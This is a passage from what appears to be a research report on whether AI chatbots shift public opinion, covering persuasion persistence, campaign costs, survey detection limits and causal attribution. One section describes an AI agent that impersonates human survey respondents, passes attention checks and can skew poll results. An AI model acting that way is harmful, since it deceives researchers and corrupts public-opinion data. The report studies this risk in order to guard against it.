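The 14% comes from the longest follow-up so far. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the same issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). A third is therefore a reasonable assumption for one month after the conversation, but too high for five to ten months after.

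### Do repeated conversations add up?

The jump from 0.15 to 1.5 points assumes that the effects stop fading after the first month. Suppose instead that people have one conversation a month for ten months, and two-thirds of each conversation's remaining effect wears off every month. A month after the last conversation, the effects of the earlier ones have almost worn off, and the total shift is about 0.2 points.

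The long follow-up suggests that the true shift is somewhere in between. If effects kept shrinking by two-thirds a month, practically nothing would remain after ten months, but 14% of the effect did. If the share remaining fell in a straight line from a third after one month to 14% after ten, ten monthly conversations would produce a shift of about 1.1 points. This is a guess, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments.

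All these calculations also assume that the tenth conversation moves people as much as the first, but it might move them less because they have already heard the best arguments. Repetition can even backfire. In an experiment described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People inclined to trust scientific authority became more supportive of action, while those who distrusted it found the messages increasingly tiring and became less supportive.

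Repeated conversations could also have effects that a single conversation can't. Kim and colleagues expect that lasting reductions in party hostility would take repeated or sustained exposure, but their participants had only one conversation. Testing this would take a larger sample. If a second conversation adds half as much as the first, researchers need roughly four times as many participants to detect the added effect as reliably as the first.

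### Which assumption matters most?

The direct shift is the product of the four terms, so doubling any of them doubles the shift, but some of the assumed values could be further off than others. Plausible figures for persistence run from 14% to about 40%, and the effects above run from 2.5 to 9 points, so neither is likely to change the answer more than about fourfold. Exposure has a much wider range, since one person may ask a chatbot about politics once a year and another every day.

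*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A mildly slanted assistant that hundreds of millions of people use could therefore have a larger total effect than a highly persuasive campaign chatbot that few people open.

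Net slant matters at least as much, because it determines which way the average moves, and a net slant near zero would leave little average shift regardless of the other factors. Audits have measured the lean of particular products on particular questions, but nobody has measured the lean of all the political answers people receive, weighted by how many people read each one. The net slant could also change suddenly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that AI companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models.

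The effect term is better measured, but it's easy to use the wrong number because AI's effect depends on what it replaces. If a chatbot's answer replaces a web search that would have moved the person just as far, the effect of using AI is zero. In the UK trial that compared the two, people's opinions moved to the left whichever they used. Among the people in the long follow-up, human persuaders had initially moved opinion 7.3 points and AI 12.9, so a campaign that replaced its human persuaders with AI would gain 5.6 points per conversation rather than 12.9. Months later, the difference was 1.5 points.

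The weakest evidence is on accumulation and spillover. For both, the model needs a number that no experiment with AI has measured.

### Would people talk to a campaign's chatbot?

Laboratory effects probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because researchers pay participants for their attention. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time.

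In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied how people feel about the prospect of such conversations. In February and March 2026, they surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade.

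Willingness to take part averaged 3.58 out of 7 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, slightly below the midpoint of 4. People were no less willing to talk to a chatbot than to a human, which suggests that they were reluctant to discuss the issue with any opponent. But AI outreach made people more inclined to avoid future contact with campaigns, by 0.38 points in the US and 0.50 in the UK. Their ratings of its acceptability and of the organisation behind it were also each about half a point lower.

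These people rated a description, so the study can't show how many would close a real chat window. They might also be more willing to talk to a campaign they agreed with, or about an issue they cared less about. Still, a campaign that used AI could persuade some people and lose goodwill among many others, and an experiment that measures only opinions on the issue would not detect that loss.

Knowing the chatbot's purpose also makes people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 UK policy positions, chosen because chatbots had been persuasive on them before. Before the chat, some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's intent and exact instructions. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion.

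Knowing that one is talking to an AI seems to matter less. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that admitted to being an AI and one that claimed to be human. A rule that requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI may therefore do little to limit their influence unless it also requires them to disclose that they are trying to persuade.

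Participants in most experiments also hear only one side. During a campaign, they would see the other side's advertisements and talk to friends who disagree.

### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

Chen, Kalla and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter, including getting the voter's attention, costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with online video advertising. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the study has since appeared in a journal, with a range of $48 to $75.

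The calculation starts from an experiment with 5,198 Americans on in-state tuition for illegal immigrants. A chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. If a chatbot conversation has the same effect outside the survey, it wins over one person in 20, so the cost per persuaded voter is 20 times the cost of a conversation. The researchers tried three ways of getting people to talk:

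| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Payment through Prolific, a survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

They assumed that the video, shown as an unskippable ad, would have only 1% of the effect it had in the survey. It would then persuade one viewer in 2,000, which at 5 cents a view would cost $100 per person persuaded.

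The comparison depends almost entirely on that 1% figure. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would persist outside a survey, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. Advertising would cost less than the cheapest chatbot if just over 2% of its survey effect persisted.

Chen and colleagues didn't reduce the chatbot's effect, and they acknowledge that this may overstate it. There is some reason to treat a chatbot differently from a YouTube ad, since someone typing a reply is paying attention, while someone waiting for a video to start may not be. But the transcripts showed that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did, so some reduction seems right.

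Newer chatbots would cost less per persuaded voter. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 points. If the same share of that effect lasted, the cost would fall by about a third, to between $31 and $47, which is still well above $7. All these figures also count a voter as persuaded if they changed their mind about tuition fees, which falls far short of changing their vote.

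A bigger problem for a campaign is getting enough people to talk to the chatbot. The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages, which is an exposure of 0.9% in the model. If every conversation pushed opinion in the same direction and had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 percentage points. Showing it to 130 million US adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. The researchers think even this estimate may be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to other organisations.

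### Why the real effects could be larger

These obstacles matter much less for an assistant that people already use every day. They open it without being paid and often ask it questions themselves. They may also trust it more than an unfamiliar chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people grow to trust them and feel attached to them, although their experiments tested only single conversations. Users also aren't told when a slanted answer to an ordinary question is meant to persuade them.

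Experiments on separate individuals also leave out spillover from users to other people, which could plausibly be as large as the direct effect. Suppose one adult in 1,000 is a journalist or teacher who relies on a slanted assistant, and each reaches 300 people, with no overlap between their audiences. Together they reach 30% of the population. If their work moves those people by half a point and the change lasts, the national average shifts by 0.15 points, as much as the direct effect in the first example.

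An effect of half a point is plausible, since political paragraphs written with commercial assistants moved readers 1.41 points further than paragraphs written without them, although that was measured immediately after reading. But journalists have editors and teachers have textbooks, and both groups may check an assistant's answers more carefully than most people do. Their own views could also outweigh any slant in the tools they use.

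### Close elections and opposite shifts

A shift of 0.15 points could still decide an election. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly divided between two candidates, and 5% of them rate their preference between 45 and 55 on a 100-point scale. If those voters are spread evenly, each point on the scale contains 50,000 people. An average shift of 0.15 points would then move about 7,500 people across the midpoint and change the margin by 15,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 presidential election, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million.

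When a result is that close, though, many other things could also have changed it, including the weather and the design of the ballot. So AI could be decisive without being an especially powerful influence. Most elections have far larger margins, and a shift of this size would not change the result.

A market of AI assistants whose slants cancel out could still polarise a country. Suppose 15% of people use an assistant that moves them a lasting 10 points one way, and another 15% use one that moves them as far the other way. The average doesn't change, but the spread of opinion can, depending on who uses which assistant. If people's choice of assistant is unrelated to their politics, the standard deviation rises only from 29 points to 29.5, because many people move towards the middle.

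If people choose assistants that share their politics, and the two groups start 29 points on either side of the average, the standard deviation rises to about 32 and the gap between the groups grows from 58 points to 78. Sycophancy could produce the same result even if everyone used the same assistant.

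## What can the World Values Survey and other long-running surveys detect?

A national survey of typical size can reliably detect a change of about 4 points on a 100-point scale between rounds. In the scaling example, AI moved a country's average by 0.15 points, or by 1.5 if the effects of ten conversations added up fully, so one country's survey would probably miss either shift. Researchers can find smaller changes by combining countries or following the same people. But changes that small can also come from new question wording, a switch to online questionnaires or a few AI-written answers.

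### How the World Values Survey works

The World Values Survey (WVS) has run since 1981 and has covered more than 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. In each round, called a wave, national teams give a common questionnaire to a sample of adults. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* classes the WVS as a repeated cross-section, meaning that a new sample answers the same questions each time. Comparing two waves can show that a country has changed, but not which people changed their minds. Some of the change also comes from young people reaching adulthood and old people dying.

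According to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*, the sample must represent at least 95% of the country's population, and most teams interview people at home. When a team draws a fully random sample, interviewers may not replace someone who refuses or is never in, according to IHSN, a catalogue of household surveys. Replacements would skew the sample toward people who are easy to find.

Researchers combine the answers into indices. One runs from traditional to secular values and draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and what children should learn. Another runs from survival to self-expression and draws on questions about happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions and homosexuality, and on a test that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists. The World Values Survey also gives instructions for building an index of "emancipative"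 values, which covers personal autonomy, equality, choice and having a say.

An index that averages several questions can make a small change across all of them easier to detect. Suppose AI moved the answers to five questions by 0.05 standard deviations each, and the answers to any two had a correlation of 0.3. Averaging removes some of the noise, so the index's standard deviation is about two-thirds that of a single question, and the same change is 0.075 standard deviations of the index. But if AI moved the answers to only one of the five questions, the index would move by 0.015 standard deviations. Most of the experiments found changes in opinion on particular issues, which an index of values could easily miss.

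### What the current waves have produced so far

The WVS launched its eighth wave in January 2024, starting with Canada and Thailand, and aims to cover more than 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025). A Greek team interviewed 1,200 people in March and April 2025, and the Indonesian sample is 2,306. The Institute for Social Research's *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey* proposes a sample of 2,500 Americans. The British team last ran the survey in 2022 and planned its next round for 2026, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* from the Policy Institute at King's.

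OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so most countries' two latest waves fall on either side of the release. But the time between the release and the later wave varies by country. Canadians who answered in early 2024 had had access to chatbots for little more than a year, while people in Britain who answered in 2026 had had access for over three. The British baseline also comes from just after the pandemic, which makes it an unusual starting point.

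The European Values Study (EVS), the WVS's partner in Europe, runs every nine years. Fieldwork began in the first country in December 2025 and in others during 2026, according to the EVS's *Survey 2026*. Under the EVS's *Cooperation agreement*, the two organisations plan to combine data from their shared questions into one dataset for 2024 to 2028.

Outside researchers have had to wait for the new data. By June 2026, the World Values Survey had announced no public release of wave 8 data, and in November the European Values Study still described its data as ending in 2020. But national teams get early access, and some have published results for their own countries.

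### Few surveys cover both values and AI use

To link a change in values to AI, researchers would want to know who uses it. The WVS wasn't designed to measure this. IPSA's *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire* invited researchers to propose questions on themes such as climate change, polarisation and the role of social media. The listed themes didn't include AI, and the deadline was 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT came out.

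*World Values Survey Wave 8* (2025), from the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis, reports that 48.8% of people thought AI was good for humanity and 32.7% thought it was bad. However, none of the Greek questionnaire's 69 topic headings is about using AI. The question about whether AI is good or bad is a poor substitute for one about use, because someone can approve of AI without ever using it, or use it daily and fear it. National teams can add up to 40 questions of their own, so they could include one about chatbots. The EVS outline lists 13 areas of interest for 2026, from family to the rule of law, but AI is not one of them.

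Other surveys do measure AI use. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup's 2026 World Poll is asking people in more than 140 countries about their awareness of, use of and attitudes to AI. They found it hard to write comparable questions because wording that is clear in one country can confuse people in another. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025), written by experts for the UN's telecommunications agency, recommends asking only about conscious use. This makes sense for a questionnaire, since people can't report what they haven't noticed, but it leaves out anyone who reads an AI-written article without knowing it.

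The most promising sources are panels, which survey the same people repeatedly. Pew Research Center asked a standing panel about AI in *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), so researchers may be able to compare each person's AI use with their political answers in other surveys. CESSDA (2026) describes a report on AI skills, use and attitudes that draws on European panel data. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* is the last of six rounds with the same participants, both AI users and non-users. But a panel that starts after people have begun using chatbots can't show what they thought beforehand.

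### Surveys that come round more often

| Survey | How often | Does it return to the same people? |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | About every five or six years | Rarely, though the Dutch team does |
| European Values Study | Every nine years | Usually not |
| European Social Survey | Every two years since 2002 | New sample each time, with an online follow-up panel in some countries |
| US General Social Survey | Since 1972, and every two years since 1994 | Sometimes, as between 2006 and 2014 |
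| American National Election Studies | Around each presidential election | Before and after the election, and some people across several elections |

Frequent surveys are useful because researchers can't tell from two waves when a change began. If a country's support for equality rose between surveys in 2018 and 2025, the whole rise might have happened before ChatGPT came out. The European Social Survey had completed ten rounds by then, each with 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory of values. Researchers can therefore see how much a value usually moves in two years before deciding that a recent change is unusual.

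Election studies are better suited to opinions on parties and policies. The British Election Study has questioned a large online panel repeatedly since 2014, so it can track the same person through several campaigns. But elections themselves move opinion, and these studies take most of their measurements when it is moving most.

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) gives national surveys a shared set of questions on a different theme each year. The 2024 theme was new, according to ISSP's *Digital Societies I* (2023), so there is no earlier round to compare it with. The 2026 questionnaire repeats many questions from 2016, well before chatbots spread, and ISSP (2024) requires every country to ask them in the same order. This will give a clean comparison over ten years, but the pandemic and the surge in prices during that period could also have changed people's answers.

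### How small a change can a survey find?

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a survey of a given size would usually find. If two waves each question $n$ different people, it is

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}}$$

standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of finding a real change of that size at 80%. $D$ is the design effect, which allows for the fact that interviewers usually visit several homes in the same area. Neighbours tend to think alike, so they add less information than people picked independently. In Greece, for example, 21.2% of people around Athens said that most people can be trusted, compared with 5.5% in the north.

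With 1,200 people per wave and a design effect of 1.5, the sample is worth 800 people picked independently, and the formula gives

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.5}{1200}} = 2.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14.$$

The minimum detectable change is 7 percentage points for an evenly split yes-or-no question, which has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and 4.2 points for a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30.

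This is 28 times the 0.15-point shift in the scaling example and nearly three times the 1.5-point shift. If opinion moved by 1.5 points, two such waves would show a statistically significant change only about one time in six. An estimate has to reach 2.9 points to be significant, so any survey that detected the shift would report it as about twice its true size or more.

Halving the smallest change a survey can detect requires four times as many people, so detecting a 1.5-point shift would take about 9,400 people in each wave, and a 0.15-point shift about 940,000. Researchers also can't enlarge the earlier wave now. If a country surveyed 1,200 people before chatbots spread, it couldn't reliably detect a change of less than 3 points even by surveying every adult today.

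| Design | Standard deviations | Evenly split question (percentage points) | 100-point scale (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 new people in each wave | 0.14 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| 2,500 new people in each wave | 0.10 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,200 people, then every adult | 0.10 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The same 1,200 people twice (correlation of 0.6) | 0.09 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 156,000 people across 92 countries in each wave | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

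These figures apply to the whole sample. Young adults use chatbots most, but only 21% of the Greek sample (about 250 people) was under 35. For this group alone, the minimum detectable change is about 9 points on the 100-point scale.

Plenty of real changes are big enough to find. These are from the Greek survey, with diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) supplying several of the comparisons:

| Question | 2017 | 2025 | Change |
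|---|---|---|---|
| Politics is important in my life | 33% | 59% | 26 percentage points |
| University matters more for a boy than a girl | 8% | 16% | 8 percentage points |
| Importance of God (1 to 10) | 8.1 | 7.0 | −12 points on a 100-point scale |
| Control over my own life (1 to 10) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 9 points on a 100-point scale |
| How democratically Greece is governed (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.6 | 2 points on a 100-point scale |

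A survey of this size can usually detect changes as large as the first four, but not one as small as the last. Trust in the European Union rose by 25 percentage points, which diaNEOsis attributes to Greece's recovery from its debt crisis. An AI effect of 1.5 points would be very hard to pick out among changes like these.

Anyone who searches a whole questionnaire for changes in opinion will also find false positives. About 150 questions in wave 8 repeat earlier ones. Even if opinion hadn't changed on any of them, seven or eight would show a statistically significant change at the 5% level in each country by chance. Researchers testing for an effect of AI should therefore specify which questions they will use before they see the data.

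### What combining countries adds

The last joint WVS and EVS dataset contains 102 surveys with more than 156,000 people from 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Two waves of that size could in principle detect an average change of 0.4 points, so they could detect the 1.5-point shift but still not the 0.15-point one.

The 0.4 figure allows only for chance in who was interviewed. Countries also change for their own reasons, which makes a change shared by all of them harder to detect. Suppose national changes typically differ from one another by 4 points, which is modest compared with the Greek figures. The smallest shared change that researchers could reliably detect across 92 countries would be about 1.2 points, three times the 0.4 figure.

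Attitudes can also move in opposite directions in different countries. The World Values Survey's *WVS Webinar on April 08. Trust in a Changing World* (2026) presents research that found a sharp worldwide decline in trust in institutions. In Greece, however, trust in parliament and the government each rose by 15 points, while trust in the courts and the police fell. Combining data from different countries could therefore hide opposite effects of AI.

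### Following the same people

A panel surveys the same people each time. This makes change easier to detect because most people differ far more from one another than from their earlier selves. If the correlation between someone's answers in the two waves is $r$, the minimum detectable change is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. A correlation of 0.6 reduces it from 4.2 points to 2.7. The gain may be smaller for single political questions, since Zaller and Feldman found that only about half of people gave the same answer six months later.

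The Dutch WVS includes a panel that compares the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026, according to Boukes's *World Value Survey*. These dates are useful for studying AI because the change from 2012 to 2020 shows how each person's views were moving before chatbots, and the change from 2020 to 2026 covers the years in which chatbots spread. If people who now use chatbots became 3 points less religious in the second period, but had also become 3 points less religious in the first, chatbots would be an unlikely explanation. Separate samples of different people couldn't show this, because we wouldn't know which of the 2012 respondents later used chatbots.

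This comparison depends on the 2026 questionnaire recording who uses AI. It also leaves out many of the people who use AI most. The WVS normally interviews adults, so the youngest people who have been in the panel since 2012 are now about 32.

People also drop out over 14 years. If only 400 of 1,200 remained, the minimum detectable change would be 4.6 points, slightly larger than with two fresh samples of 1,200. Those who stay may be more settled and more interested in politics than those who leave, which could make the country look more stable than it is. Panels work best with short gaps between surveys and new recruits to replace those who leave.

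### When the same question measures something else

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in different groups, countries or years. A simple model of a survey answer is

$$\text{answer} = a + b \times \text{opinion} + \text{error}.$$

Here $a$ is the answer that someone with an opinion of zero would give, and $b$ is how much answers change with opinions. Researchers can compare averages from two years only if $a$ and $b$ have stayed the same. If a new wording raises $a$ by 2 points, the average answer rises by 2 points without anyone changing their mind.

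The Greek survey has an example of how a change in question wording could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. The average answer to whether science and technology had made the world better or worse fell from 7.4 out of 10 in 2017 to 6.4 in 2025, a drop of 11 points on a 100-point scale. But the wording also changed between those years, according to a note beneath the results. The two versions are close in meaning, so opinion may well have soured too, but these results can't show by how much. Giving each version to a random half of the 2025 sample would have shown how much the wording affected the answers.

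Identical wording doesn't guarantee invariance either. In the 2025 Greek survey, 77.4% of respondents chose "fighting rising prices" from a list of national priorities, but as Schwartz warned, this answer may reflect inflation rather than materialist values.

Comparisons between countries are more disputed. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the two main WVS indices and concluded that they aren't comparable across most countries. Welzel and colleagues (2021) replied in *Non-Invariance?* that an index can fail such tests for technical reasons, for example when nearly everyone in a country answers at one end of the scale. They added that the indices still predict how countries differ in other respects. The dispute matters less for changes within one country, where a distortion that stays the same in both waves cancels out.

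AI may change what some questions mean. Someone who told an interviewer in early 2024 that AI was good for humanity was judging different products from someone who said so in 2026. The answers could change because the technology changed, even if people's values stayed the same.

### Changes in how people answer, and in who answers

People may answer differently when an interviewer is present. In Greece, 92% of respondents said that they always or usually vote, but official turnout in the June 2023 election was 53%. Some respondents may have exaggerated, and voters may also be more willing to take part in surveys. Constant exaggeration would not distort comparisons over time, but a change in survey method could alter how much people exaggerate.

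Such changes are common. Switzerland used both face-to-face interviews and online questionnaires for the EVS in 2017, but only online questionnaires in 2026, according to FORS's *EVS in a nutshell*. If people are more willing to say they aren't religious online than to an interviewer, the Swiss will appear to have become less religious even if they haven't. The European Social Survey is also moving towards questionnaires that people complete themselves, and is using both these and interviews in its 2025–26 round so that researchers can compare the two methods.

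Falling response rates cause a similar problem. The US General Social Survey got answers from about 60% of the people it selected in 2018, but only about 17% in 2021, after it had moved mostly online during the pandemic. Over the same period, the share of respondents who called themselves very happy fell from around 30% to around 19%. The pandemic surely made many people less happy, but the survey method and the mix of respondents changed at the same time, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

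A low response rate doesn't have to distort the results. What matters is how far the people who answer differ from those who don't:

$$\text{error in the average} = \text{share who don't answer} \times \text{gap between the two groups}.$$

Suppose people who answer a survey average 2 points higher on trust than people who don't. At a response rate of 60%, the survey overstates trust by 0.8 points. At 20%, it overstates trust by 1.6 points. If the response rate fell from 60% to 20%, measured trust would therefore rise by 0.8 points even if actual trust had not changed. That is five times the smaller shift in the scaling example.

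Weighting can correct some imbalances. The Indonesian sample had 1,370 women and 928 men, so researchers can count each man's answers more heavily. This reduces the sample's precision by only about 4%. But as in the persuasion experiments, weighting can't correct for whatever makes people willing to take part.

### When AI fills in the questionnaire

Chatbots can also change a survey's results by answering it. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys. It poses as a person with a given age, education and political views, remembers its earlier answers, and writes in a style that fits its assigned education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. When Westwood told it to favour one side, it could also skew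 a poll's results.

This shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many survey answers already come from agents. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of participants on a paid research site said they had used a language model to help answer questions that ask for a written reply. Most of a values questionnaire only requires ticking boxes, which takes less effort than writing, so people may have less reason to use AI for it. But someone who is paid per survey could have AI complete the whole questionnaire.

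A small share of AI-written answers could look like an effect of AI on public opinion, even if nobody's opinion had changed. If a share $c$ of the answers come from AI, and they differ from human answers by an average of $d$ points, the survey's average moves by $c \times d$. If $d$ is 20 points, AI would have to write fewer than one interview in 100 to produce the entire 0.15-point shift, and 7.5 in 100 to produce the 1.5-point shift.

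AI answers could also create a false impression that people's views are converging. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 30 and the AI's ratings have the same average but a standard deviation of 10. If AI wrote a tenth of the answers, the overall standard deviation would fall to 28.6.

The risk of fake or chatbot-written responses depends on how a survey recruits its participants. Anyone can try to join a commercial online panel, and the Greek team recruited part of its sample through one. The Swiss team draws names at random from an official register, so outsiders can't sign up invented people, but an invited person could still ask a chatbot to complete the form. Interviews at home are the safest but cost the most.

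Contamination also matters for the experiments, many of which recruited people through online panels. If AI agents were equally common in both groups and ignored what they were shown, they would make a real effect look smaller. But Westwood's agent could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it, which would make a real effect look larger or make one appear where none exists.

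One check for AI-written answers is to interview half of a sample in person and let the other half answer online. A large gap between the halves would suggest that AI wrote some of the online answers, although people's greater frankness online could also cause it. With 600 people in each half and the same design effect of 1.5, this check could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more on a 100-point scale. It would detect AI-written answers if they were very common, but would probably miss the few needed to produce a false 1.5-point change in national opinion.

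## Why is a change in public opinion hard to attribute to AI?

A change in public opinion is hard to attribute to AI because many other things could have caused it, and because AI has reached so many people that few unexposed people are left for comparison. Suppose surveys show that average support for a policy has risen by 3 points on a 100-point scale since chatbots spread, and that changes in question wording or sampling and AI-written answers can't explain the rise. AI could still have caused all, some or none of it.

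### AI users differ from other people

AI users and non-users probably differed before AI arrived, so a difference in their opinions now may not be an effect of AI. This problem is called selection. In Pew's election survey, adults under 50 were nearly three times as likely as older adults to use chatbots for election information, so a political difference between young and old could easily be mistaken for an effect of chatbots. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for traits they didn't measure, such as curiosity or trust in technology.

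The mix of users also changes as a technology spreads. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) suggests that heavy use of a chatbot for schoolwork in poorer countries may partly reflect students adopting it first. Suppose people under 35 rate a policy 60 on average, older people rate it 50, and nobody ever changes their mind. If 80% of AI users are under 35 in one survey and 50% are in the next, the average rating among users falls from 58 to 55.

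People's politics can also affect their use of AI, which is called reverse causation. For example, conservatives might choose Grok because they expect it to agree with them. The same problem arises in research on television. In 2000, 37.5% of people who watched Fox News, a conservative US cable channel, called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of people who didn't watch it. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) point out in *The Fox News Effect* that the channel may have persuaded its viewers, or Republicans may have chosen to watch it.

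Politics also affects what people ask chatbots. Zu found that US users took more political positions with chatbots after the 2024 election result. Someone who is becoming angrier about immigration may start asking a chatbot about it, and a survey would then find that heavy users have stronger views.

### Other events happen at the same time

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the 2022 US midterms and five months after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. A before-and-after comparison of US opinion would include the effects of all three events. This timing also complicates *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), a study of Reddit posts.

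A political event can also change both AI and public opinion. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025. The share of Covid searches that returned an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. The researchers link this rise to Donald Trump's return to office, because on his first day he signed an order ending government efforts to block misinformation online. If Americans' views on vaccines changed over the same period, the AI answers or the new administration might be responsible.

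### Generations replace one another

National opinion can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a tenth of adults die between two surveys and an equal number of young people reach adulthood. If those who died rated a policy 40 on average and the new adults rate it 60, the national average rises by 2 points. AI may still have contributed, because the new adults could have been using chatbots for years before they were old enough to be surveyed.

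Researchers try to separate age effects, which come with getting older; period effects, which reach everyone in a given year; and cohort effects, which are lasting differences between people born at different times. AI could produce a period effect, or a cohort effect if it mainly influences people while they are young.

The trouble is that anyone's birth year is the survey year minus their age (give or take a birthday), so the three can't vary independently. Here are two explanations of the same rise in support:

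| Points added by | If the times changed | If people and generations changed |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of age | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each later survey year | 0.3 | 0 |
| Each later birth year | 0 | 0.3 |

Both explanations predict that 40-year-olds and 60-year-olds will agree with each other in any one survey, that average support will rise by 2.4 points in eight years, and that each person's own support will rise by the same amount. Researchers therefore couldn't tell which explanation is right, even with a perfect survey of the whole population or a panel that follows the same people over time.

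*Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* sets out the general problem. If the yearly effects of age and birth year both go up by any number $s$, and the yearly effect of the survey year goes down by $s$, the predictions change by

$$s \times (\text{age} - \text{survey year} + \text{birth year}) = 0.$$

To choose between the explanations, researchers need an assumption from outside the data. If they assume that getting older doesn't change support for the policy, the whole rise in the example is a period effect. If they assume only that each year of age adds between 0 and 0.1 points, each survey year adds between 0.2 and 0.3 points.

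This problem affects only steady trends. If support suddenly jumped by 3 points in every age group in 2023, researchers could identify the jump as a period effect, though they still wouldn't know which event that year caused it. But AI's influence would more likely build slowly as more people used it, and a slow rise is much harder to distinguish from ageing and generational change.

### A difference-in-differences example

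A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group. This removes any fixed difference between the groups and the effect of any event that moves both equally.

Suppose a panel follows the same people from before chatbots until after they spread. Support for a policy rises by 5 points among people who became AI users and by 2 points among people who didn't. The estimated effect of AI is

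$$5 - 2 = 3 \text{ points}.$$

This estimate is right only if users would also have risen by 2 points without AI, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can use earlier waves of the panel to check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before AI. If future users were already gaining 2 points more per wave than everyone else, and would have kept doing so, the estimate falls to 1 point.

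Spillovers cause an error in the other direction. Suppose the trends were parallel, but AI-written articles and posts moved non-users up by 1 point. Without AI, both groups would have risen by only 1 point. The true effect on users is therefore 4 points, so the estimate of 3 is too low.

The error is proportionally larger for the country as a whole. If 40% of people use AI, it moved the national average by 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 points. Multiplying the 3-point estimate by the 40% who use AI would give 1.2 points, little more than half the true figure.

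Chance variation can also hide an effect of AI use. With 600 users, 600 non-users and the same assumptions as in the earlier panel example, a difference-in-differences study could reliably detect only effects of about 5.3 points or more. This is twice the smallest change the panel could detect in its whole sample, because each group is half the size of that sample and the study compares two uncertain changes.

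### Designs that could do better

Several kinds of study rely less on people's own choices about AI, or record those choices more precisely.

| Design | What it can estimate | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Months of randomised access or encouragement | The effect of giving people an AI tool or paying them to use it | The control group uses other AI tools, and people drop out |
| Panel linked to usage logs | How opinions change after particular answers | People choose what to ask and whether to share their logs |
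| Staggered launch | The effect of a tool on a whole community | The later places may be on a different trend, or soon get the tool too |
| Ban or outage | The short-term effect of losing a tool | People find a way round it, and opinions may outlast the exposure |
| Abrupt model update | The effect of a change in the answers | Everyone gets it at once, or nobody outside the company knows the date |

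### What worked for television and Facebook

Fox News started in October 1996 and reached American towns unevenly, because cable systems had room for a limited number of channels and cable companies signed agreements with it at different times. DellaVigna and Kaplan studied 9,256 towns, 20% of which had the channel by November 2000. They compared the change in the Republican vote between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without it.

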